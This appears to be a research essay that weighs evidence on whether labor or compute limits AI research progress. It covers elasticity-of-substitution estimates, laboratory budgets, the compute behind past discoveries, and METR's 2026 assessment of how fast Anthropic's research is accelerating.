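In the nine combinations, the agents have their own chips, whereas in a software-only takeoff they would share a fixed supply with the experiments. An additional set of runs could therefore fix the total number of chips and vary how many of them run the agents. An average Opus 5.5 run in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment cost $282, of which about $100 was for the H100 and most of the rest was for the AI agents. Customers pay more than the compute costs, but the figures still suggest that AI labor could take far more than the 5% of chips that Kokotajlo and Lifland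 assume, at least when experiments are this small.

Using people instead of agents would make the experiment more realistic but harder to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many software developers declined to join a METR experiment because they didn't want to do some tasks without AI. Their absence probably made the estimated benefit of AI too low. It was also hard to measure the time spent on each task when developers ran several agents at once. An experiment with people could avoid the recruitment problem by giving everyone an AI model and varying which one, as METR did in its later pilot.

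Finally, the design should include experiments of more than one size. A team can run hundreds of trials with tiny models on 16 chips, but may manage only a few with models a hundred times larger. If extra labor helps less as models grow, results from one-chip tasks will make a takeoff look easier than it would be at a leading laboratory. Repeating just the four corner arms with larger models would show whether this happens, though the cost would rise quickly.

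## Estimates from laboratories' spending, staff and past discoveries

Historical records are the closest substitute for a factorial experiment on a whole laboratory. They include what laboratories bought as prices changed and how much compute their best-known methods took to develop.

### Inferring σ from prices

Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the past decade. If laboratories can easily replace labor with compute, they should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this idea to estimate σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Assuming that laboratories minimize their costs, they fit this equation:

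ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

Each company has its own constant, so σ comes from changes within companies over time.

Every number in the equation involves some guesswork. Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where available, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips that each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's research compute as a third of the total training compute of its notable models because, according to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

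The estimated σ was 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Even with the larger standard error, the 95% interval is roughly 1.3 to 3.9, entirely above the Cobb-Douglas value of 1.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ again, assuming that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments rather than the amount of compute, because experiments may have to grow with leading models. They defined this number as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which corresponds to the law of the minimum.

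### Why one assumption reverses the answer

A made-up example with round numbers shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions.

1. The price of compute halves relative to wages, while the largest training runs become eight times as big. A laboratory responds by using six times as much research compute per researcher.
2. Its spending on compute therefore triples relative to its spending on wages, since 6 × ½ = 3.
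3. If researchers need compute, the price of what they need has halved, and the laboratory buys six times as much of it per researcher. This gives σ = ln 6 / ln 2 = 2.58.
4. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, each one now takes eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much. The laboratory runs 6/8, or 0.75 times, as many per researcher. This gives σ = ln 0.75 / ln ¼ = 0.21.

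In both readings, compute takes a growing share of the research budget. Economists expect an input's share of spending to grow when it gets cheaper and has good substitutes, or when it gets more expensive and has poor substitutes. The readings differ on whether the relevant input got cheaper or more expensive.

The second estimate has a further problem because it rests on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, which implies that every company runs the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, leaving only headcount to explain. The −0.10 means that headcount hardly changed with relative prices after accounting for training compute, which is much less informative than a direct measurement of how laboratories substitute between experiments and people. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that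 this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

In the paper, they don't choose between the two versions. In an earlier online discussion, they said they would pick the version with near-frontier experiments if they had to. They reasoned that adding training compute to the first equation should not change σ if that equation is right, but it changed σ a great deal. They conceded that this argument is far from conclusive, because if both equations are wrong, the added variable could make the estimate worse. They came away thinking that compute could be a major bottleneck, but their views did not change much.

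### Corrections and robustness checks

The table gives the main variations. The standard errors in parentheses allow for errors in the data, except in the last row.

| Version | σ if researchers need compute | σ if they need near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
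| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

In the first column of the robustness checks, the estimate for 2020 onward is compatible with a σ on either side of 1, and the estimate with an adjusted compute price is slightly below 1. Whitfill and Wu describe all the checks as qualitatively similar to the main estimates, which isn't quite right for this column.

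That adjustment began when a reader objected that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the price of useful compute has fallen even faster than chip rental prices. Whitfill and Wu agreed, assumed that algorithms become twice as efficient every eight months, and got an estimate of 0.89.

However, the correction seems incomplete because it changes only the price. If algorithms become four times as efficient, each researcher also has four times as much useful compute. In the example above, the price of useful compute would fall to an eighth relative to wages, and useful compute per researcher would rise 24-fold, which gives a σ of 1.53. Correcting the price alone gives 0.86, close to the published figure. If an input keeps getting cheaper and still takes a growing share of the budget, this model implies a σ above 1 however fast the price falls. A full correction would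 probably lower the estimate from 2.58 but leave it above 1.

### Weaknesses in the data and the method

Another reader pointed out that the method gives OpenAI about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of research compute for 2023 and 2024 together. That would cost about $30 million, but OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The reply was that a proportional error does not affect σ, since multiplying every compute figure by 30 changes only the constant. This is correct, but nobody knows whether the error was proportional.

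Later evidence suggests that a single ratio doesn't describe all laboratories and years well. Based on the shares that Denain and Wu report, OpenAI spent about 9 times as much on everything other than final training runs as on the runs themselves, Z.ai 7 times as much and MiniMax 3 times. These figures don't show how the ratio changes within a company, which is what would bias σ.

Pay is hard to measure too. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40% of total compensation, but AI companies pay their staff largely in equity, which has become much more valuable since 2017. If pay in the example had doubled without the data showing it, wages would have risen fourfold relative to compute, and σ would be 1.29 instead of 2.58. Headcounts are also uncertain. Market research firms' figures for OpenAI since 2023 are about twice as high as those in media reports.

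Even with perfect data, the estimates would be open to bias because prices do not vary at random. If researchers became better at using chips, for example, laboratories would pay them more and also give them more compute. Wages and compute per researcher would then rise together even if compute and researchers could not replace each other. To reduce this bias, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the relative price that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers, an approach called an instrumental variable. The results barely changed. But much of the movement in relative prices comes from compute getting cheaper, and using local wages does not separate the effect of that from other changes in AI over the same decade.

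The method also assumes that laboratories had the mix of compute and labor they wanted at market prices. Readers questioned this because fast-growing companies struggle to train and manage recruits, and because some compute came through partnerships such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Whitfill and Wu agreed that hiring costs and bulk discounts could bias the estimate of σ, especially between 2021 and 2024, and suggested adding the previous year's staff to the equation to partly correct this. They also agreed that treating all labor as identical leaves out differences in speed and ability, which companies can increase only to a limited extent by hiring. An AI system that thinks much faster than people might replace compute in ways that a larger staff can't.

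σ may also change over time. Whitfill and Wu noted in reply to a comment that if σ starts above 1 and later falls below it, AI progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down. The data can't rule this out, since they end before AI did much of the research and cover much smaller changes in labor than a takeoff would bring.

If labor has an output elasticity of 0.25 today and then grows 900-fold while compute stays fixed, the effect on research speed depends heavily on σ. Research would become about 100 times as fast if σ is 2.58, 5.5 times as fast if σ is 1, 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, and no faster if σ is 0.

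### Reading elasticities from budgets

A simpler method uses one year's spending. If a laboratory uses the cheapest mix of inputs, the output elasticity of each input is proportional to the spending on it. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the two elasticities sum to 1, labor's is 0.41 and compute's is 0.59. With a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling the staff would make research 1.33 times as fast, and doubling the compute 1.50 times as fast.

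These figures depend heavily on accounting. According to Epoch AI, the $1 billion is amortized, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which would put the spending incurred in 2024 at $2 billion. OpenAI also reported $3 billion of training compute, and outsiders don't know how it separates training from research. The table shows how much these accounting choices change the estimates, along with newer figures that Epoch AI collected for three other companies.

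| Company and period | Compute | Staff | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, research compute as reported | $1 billion | $0.7 billion | 41% |
| OpenAI 2024, research compute without amortization | $2 billion | $0.7 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI 2024, all research and development compute | $5 billion | $0.7 billion | 12% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
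| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic 2025 | $4.1 billion | under $2.9 billion | under 41% |

The Anthropic figure is an upper limit because the $2.9 billion includes every expense other than compute. For MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, the compute column includes final training runs. Staff costs include people who don't do research, which overstates labor's share. The OpenAI salaries presumably leave out equity, which understates labor's share there. If salaries were 40% of total pay at OpenAI, labor's share would be 64% in the first row and 26% in the third.

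One company's accounts for one year are consistent with a labor elasticity anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.64. With a Cobb-Douglas function, ten times the labor would make research 1.3 times as fast at the low end of that range and 4.3 times as fast at the high end. The two Chinese companies' shares are both about a quarter, but those companies face different wages and have less access to advanced chips than OpenAI, so OpenAI's true share could easily differ.

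Budget shares can also conflict with people's guesses about how much each input speeds up research. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. That implies a labor elasticity about 2.5 times that of compute, yet Anthropic spends more on compute. Whitfill and Wu replied with the OpenAI figures, in which spending on salaries is 0.7 times spending on research compute. The guessed ratio and the spending ratio would then differ by a factor of 3.5. Either the guess is wrong or laboratories are not using the cheapest mix of inputs, perhaps because hiring has large costs beyond salaries.

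Rapid growth makes a balanced mix of compute and researcher labor less likely. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was close to $10 billion in July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this spending goes to serving customers. A company growing that fast will also pay for capacity before its researchers are ready to use it, and its accounts for one quarter may be weak evidence of how much compute or labor adds to research that quarter.

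A more basic problem is that accounts record the cost of AI workers as compute, although a model that writes code or plans an experiment is supplying cognitive labor. As AI takes over more of the work, labor's share of spending will appear to shrink even if labor matters as much as ever. For 2026, a useful budget share would have to count spending on the chips that run AI workers as labor.

Even accurate spending shares could not show whether a laboratory's research follows the law of the minimum or a Cobb-Douglas function, because both can produce identical accounts.

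### How much compute past discoveries took

If major discoveries needed only small experiments, compute might be less of a constraint than the version with near-frontier experiments implies. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used to train their open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett estimated how much compute the original paper's experiments used and how powerful the hardware was.

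Many methods needed little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 methods used negligible compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and so can be tested without a full training run. Some of these needed many chips at once, but only briefly.

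Barnett then estimated that limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have excluded only about half of the discoveries. Researchers under such a limit would have used compute more sparingly, so fewer discoveries might have been lost.

Barnett's count doesn't rule out compute as a limiting input, because it covers only the published experiments behind successful methods. It leaves out failed ideas, early trials and later tests at larger scale. Even if each test takes little compute, a laboratory that tries 100 ideas for each one that works would find good ideas sooner with more chips. Estimating an output elasticity requires knowing how many more discoveries researchers make when they have more compute, and a list of discoveries doesn't contain that information.

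Among methods that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the compute used to develop each one also rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The most demanding method, which trains a model to predict several words at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 10,000 times as much as the Transformer. If the trend continues, the typical project will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Barnett thinks compute limits near that level may slow progress, although the largest training runs of 2025 used 10 to 100 times as much.

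### Gains that appear only at large scale

A method that takes little compute to discover may still need a great deal of it to be very useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They took a small, modern Transformer and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of the changes had saved less than half the compute. Together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

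Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to 2023 training budgets, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the Transformer. Another 3.7-fold gain came from a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the analysis can explain.

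The exact figures are uncertain. They extrapolate far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so a small error in a trend's slope becomes a large error in the result. More careful tuning might also have helped the LSTM, and the experiments did not test better training data. But the Transformer's advantage already grew with scale among the small models, so that finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

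*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classifies past methods in a similar way. It also counts the Transformer among the advances that depend on large amounts of compute, but attributes a large part of progress to methods that help at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the benefit of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant factor of two, whereas *Rethinking LLM Advancement* classifies it as dependent on compute.

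### Whether the two records conflict

Barnett measures how much compute methods took to develop and concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues measure how much methods help at different scales and warn that such limits may slow progress substantially. These conclusions conflict less than they first appear to. The Transformer, for example, took little compute to develop but became far more valuable as training budgets grew.

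Chinchilla scaling is a better example than the Transformer of compute limiting discovery. Its experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the Transformer's. Earlier researchers had studied the same question with smaller models and recommended the wrong balance between model size and training data, but the mistake barely affected performance at the scales they tested. A laboratory restricted to small experiments might have found the Transformer, which was the larger gain, and missed Chinchilla scaling. With only two cases, it is hard to say which is more typical.

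Gundlach and colleagues' result also changes how much we can infer about a software-only takeoff from past software progress. They estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in the same period at a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Much of the remaining progress came from using known methods in ever larger training runs, and that progress would stop if the hardware stopped growing. For example, if training budgets keep growing, a mixture-of-experts Transformer appears to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM even if nobody discovers anything, but it doesn't improve relative to an ordinary Transformer. However, a laboratory in a takeoff would start with today's very large stock of chips, so it could benefit immediately from any new method that works best at large scale.

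Barnett's growth rate also helps in choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two assumptions, which measure research input as either compute or the number of near-frontier experiments. Compute per discovery grew 2.5-fold a year, while training budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold. The compute needed per experiment therefore seems to have grown roughly as the two-thirds power of the size of training runs, which lies between the two assumptions. In the earlier example, where training runs became eight times as big, an experiment would then need four times the compute.

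No σ of zero or more fits this compromise. Each experiment would cost twice as much relative to wages, yet the laboratory would run 1.5 times as many per researcher. With σ at zero or above, a rise in an input's relative price can't increase its relative use. Research probably came to rely more on large experiments, which means a higher weight on compute in the CES formula. If that weight drifts over time, data in which everything trends in one direction can't separate the drift from σ, and neither of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates is reliable.

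### What manufacturing can add

Before Whitfill and Wu, the main empirical estimate in this debate came from US manufacturing. In 2014, the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated σ between capital and labor at about 0.7 for the sector as a whole. If the same value held for AI research, a laboratory whose labor elasticity is 0.25 could at most double its pace of research by adding labor.

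However, there is little reason to expect the same value in AI laboratories. A factory's machines make its product, while a laboratory's chips test whether ideas work, and a good enough researcher may not need the test. A laboratory with 900 times its present labor would also differ from today's much more than factories differ from one another. The estimate is mainly useful for showing that inputs can be complements even when businesses have had decades to find substitutes.

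Oberfield and Raval's method is more useful here than their estimate. They compared plants in places with different wages at the same time, so changes in technology that affected all plants could not distort the result. They also separated substitution within a plant from shifts of production between plants. An equivalent study of AI would compare many research groups that face different prices for chips and staff in the same year, and would ideally separate substitution within a project from shifts between a laboratory's projects. There are too few leading laboratories for this, but universities and smaller companies could provide enough groups, if their research responds to compute as the leading laboratories' research does.

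## What is seen at laboratories where AI already does much of the research work

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024. Since then, AI has increased the cognitive labor at leading laboratories far faster than hiring could, which is roughly the change the takeoff argument describes. The best-documented case is Anthropic, where an outside team spent eleven weeks in 2026 measuring how much the pace of progress had changed.

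### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

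The main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which made its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure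 nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks.

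Anthropic's estimates are similar. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. This agreement adds only a little support, because METR and Anthropic used the same internal data.

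### What researchers say is holding them back

METR published very little about experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026) looked for relevant statements in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, and Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, reports only two. METR ruled out the growth of training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and it saw no significant bottlenecks in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck of any kind that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind this conclusion.

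Even if nothing stops the acceleration, more compute might still speed up research, so compute could be a limiting input. The forecast also concerns a company that keeps adding chips. In Tadepalli's reading, Anthropic won't run short of experiment compute because it can assign more compute to research. That reasoning would not apply in a software-only takeoff.

The interviews suggest that coding is no longer the main constraint. One researcher at Anthropic described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Ideas count as labor, so this researcher is describing being limited by both labor and compute. Another said that people can try ten ideas at once and see what works, an approach that uses compute in place of judgment.

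Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind two of Anthropic's products, also says that coding is no longer the bottleneck (Richmond 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*). But product teams mostly don't run training experiments, so her account doesn't show how much compute limits research.

In one Anthropic project, AI agents replaced much of the human research labor, but compute was still needed to test their method at full scale. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using about $18,000 of compute over 800 cumulative hours. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in production.

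### From faster researchers to faster progress

Most of the debate about these figures uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. (Mythos Preview is a Claude model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organizations.) The formula is a Cobb-Douglas function:

software progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

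Compute here means compute used for experiments. Compute, labor and the pace of software progress each equal 1 for a laboratory that gets no help from AI. Labor equals 4 if AI helps the company as much as having its employees do everything four times as fast, including reading, thinking and meetings. Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration". Hiring four times as many people would help much less. An AI that did last week's tasks in a quarter of the time would also help much less, because some of those tasks were low-value work that people would have skipped without AI.

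Greenblatt worked through the case of a fourfold speed-up because Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview:

1. With compute unchanged, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times as fast.
2. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of all AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect.
3. Overall progress therefore becomes ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast.

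The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and the choice makes a large difference.

| Labor exponent | Compute exponent | Software progress with 4× labor | Overall progress with 4× labor | Labor needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7× |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.1× | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 21× |

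Anthropic was more pessimistic about what labor can do. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. In Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to a labor exponent of 0.25, which is close to labor's share of spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. Greenblatt thinks the model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, would require about an eightfold speed-up, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.44. Anthropic may have been using "uplift" more loosely, in which case its 40-fold figure isn't comparable with the others.

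The predicted speedup depends on the form of the function as well as the exponents. Suppose labor and compute start with the same elasticities, 0.55 and 0.45, but σ is 0.5 instead of 1. Four times the labor would then make software progress only 1.7 times as fast. Even unlimited labor would make it at most 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress at most 1.8 times. If overall progress at Anthropic has really doubled, this version can be right only if experiment compute grew faster than before.

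### Inferring the speed-up of labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs this kind of model backwards, from faster progress to faster labor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The inference has three steps:

1. Overall progress has doubled, but training compute has not sped up. Software progress must therefore have more than doubled, to perhaps 2.5 to 3 times its old pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.
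2. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, each has an exponent of 0.5. With compute unchanged, labor must have increased by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After a year at double speed, a laboratory faces problems it would otherwise have met a year later, but it has had only one year of hiring. AI has to make up the difference, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

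Cotra calls this figure very uncertain. Without the third step, Greenblatt's exponents and METR's central estimate of 1.9 imply that labor sped up about 4.7-fold. METR's 95% interval implies a 2.8-fold to 11-fold speedup, and its estimate of 1.4 for all developers implies a 2.4-fold speedup.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. Such reports are unreliable, which weakens this support. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The next month, Greenblatt's best guess was a serial labor acceleration of only 1.55 times. If the newer reports are too high by the same proportion, the 12-fold speed-up would be about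 4.7-fold.

However, Greenblatt may have been too sceptical. A labor speed-up of 1.55 would make overall progress only 1.18 times as fast, well below what METR found a few months later. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Newer models can explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Other surveys give lower numbers than the staff reports. In one that METR published in May 2026, participants said AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and their speed by 3 times. They estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times a year earlier and expected it to be 2.5 times a year later. METR warns that even these answers may be too high. It also concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence because the sample was small, the wording was poor, and people are bad at judging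 how much AI helps them.

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic models, the increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and other work, eight times the code doubles output when the exponent on code is one-third. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with this conclusion.

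A labor speed-up of well over 2x therefore seems likely. The evidence for one as high as 10x is much weaker, and it depends on experiment compute having kept to its earlier trend.

### The compute that faster researchers need

Tadepalli disputes that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company has a reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, the extra progress from one more unit of compute is:

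0.45 × (labor/compute)^0.55

How much another chip adds to software progress depends only on the ratio of labor to compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive, while the cost of compute and the value of research stay the same. Another chip then adds more than it did before, until the company also has K times as much experiment compute, so the company should keep adding compute up to that point. Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%.

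Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. AI labor then accounts for 44% of the total acceleration and extra experiment compute for 36%, which leaves 20% unexplained. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, AI labor's share would be 56% or 24%.

If Tadepalli is right, researchers have sped up much less than Cotra infers. A 2.5-fold increase in software progress would double overall progress. It requires 5.3 times the labor if compute stays on trend, but only 2.5 times if compute increases by the same factor. That is closer to the answers in METR's survey than to the staff reports of a 12-fold speed-up. If labor had sped up 12-fold and compute had increased to match, overall progress would be about eight times as fast, which nobody has observed. Either the staff reports are too high, or experiment compute has not kept up with labor, or diminishing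 returns have offset much of the extra effort.

Tadepalli's argument is weakest in assuming a constant marginal cost of compute. Anthropic has to buy extra chips in a tight market or take them from training and from paying customers, and each chip probably costs it more than the last. A company facing rising costs would add less compute, so more of the credit would go to AI. The table shows how the split changes under Greenblatt's main exponents if the company keeps adding compute until the next unit isn't worth its cost.

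| Rise in marginal cost each time compute doubles | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share of the total acceleration | Compute's share of the total acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 36% |
| 1.15× | 63% | 50% | 30% |
| 1.5× | 72% | 57% | 23% |
| 2.5× | 81% | 64% | 16% |
| 4× | 85% | 68% | 12% |

Tadepalli emphasizes that costs would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI to account for 80% of the combined gain. But the post's main claim, that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, fails once costs rise by more than about 15% with each doubling, which seems quite possible during a chip shortage. Compute's contribution remains substantial even at much higher costs, and it is larger still if labor and compute are complements (σ below 1). In that case, according to Tadepalli, AI would account for less than 75% of the combined gain even if costs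 rose fourfold with each doubling.

Another objection is that Anthropic may not have been able to move compute to research quickly enough. For AI to account for 80% of the combined gain, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. If labor had sped up fourfold, for example, experiment compute would have risen only about 1.5-fold above its trend, instead of fourfold. Tadepalli finds this implausible because leading laboratories constantly argue over how to divide their compute. These arguments are a good reason to think laboratories would notice the need for more research compute, but they might still be unable to meet it. In this example, AI's share of the gain would fall below half only if experiment compute had risen at least 2.8-fold.

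METR's 80% figure would also hold if labor had an exponent of around 0.9. Tadepalli considers an exponent that high implausible because laboratories spend less on staff than on research compute, and even the highest labor elasticity consistent with OpenAI's accounts was 0.64.

### Who gets the credit, and why it matters for policy

METR and Tadepalli may agree about what happened. Suppose labor and experiment compute have both increased 2.5-fold because of AI. Software progress would be 1.66 times as fast with only the extra labor, 1.51 times as fast with only the extra compute, and 2.5 times as fast with both. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, neither increase would have happened without AI, so it is reasonable to credit AI with the full 2.5-fold speedup. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. But to predict what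 would happen if compute stopped growing, we need to separate the effect of labor from the effect of compute.

The choice affects Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra describes two conditions for the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Suppose extra experiment compute caused a third of the acceleration. Whether Anthropic meets the second condition then depends on whether compute it bought because of AI counts as AI's contribution.

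Tadepalli concludes that governments should look more favorably on limits on research compute. The AI Futures Project has proposed caps on compute for both research and training. Such a cap would directly limit one source of the acceleration if experiment compute contributed a large part of it, but might seem to miss the cause if most of the acceleration came from AI labor alone.

But the effect of a cap depends on the output elasticity of compute today, not on how much compute contributed to last year's acceleration. Even if Anthropic had added no experiment compute and AI labor had caused all of the acceleration, halving experiment compute would still make software progress about 27% slower with Greenblatt's exponents, or between 19% and 38% slower with the alternative exponents. Tadepalli's policy could therefore be right even if the 44% is wrong. And even if compute did contribute a lot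 in the past, a cap might not work well, because laboratories might find ways to learn more from each experiment.

### Two arms of a four-arm experiment

Anthropic before October 2025 resembles the control group in a factorial experiment. A year later, it resembles the group given both more labor and more compute, if its experiment compute rose along with its labor. The groups given only more labor or only more compute are missing, so several kinds of limitation could explain how research progress responded.

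The table lists five explanations for a 2.5-fold increase in the pace of software progress. The increases in compute are relative to its earlier trend. The last two columns show how much faster research would become if the laboratory now doubled one input.

| Explanation | Increase in labor | Increase in experiment compute | Effect of doubling labor now | Effect of doubling compute now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
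| Cobb-Douglas, only labor increased | 5.3× | None | 1.46× | 1.37× |
| Cobb-Douglas, both increased | 2.5× | 2.5× | 1.46× | 1.37× |
| Law of the minimum, inputs balanced | 2.5× | 2.5× | None | None |
| Law of the minimum, plenty of spare compute | 2.5× | Any | 2× | None |
| Law of the minimum, plenty of spare labor | Any | 2.5× | None | 2× |

METR's public figures are compatible with all five, which lead to opposite predictions about a software-only takeoff. In the first two, more AI labor would still help, though less than proportionally. In the third and fifth, it would not help until the laboratory got more chips.

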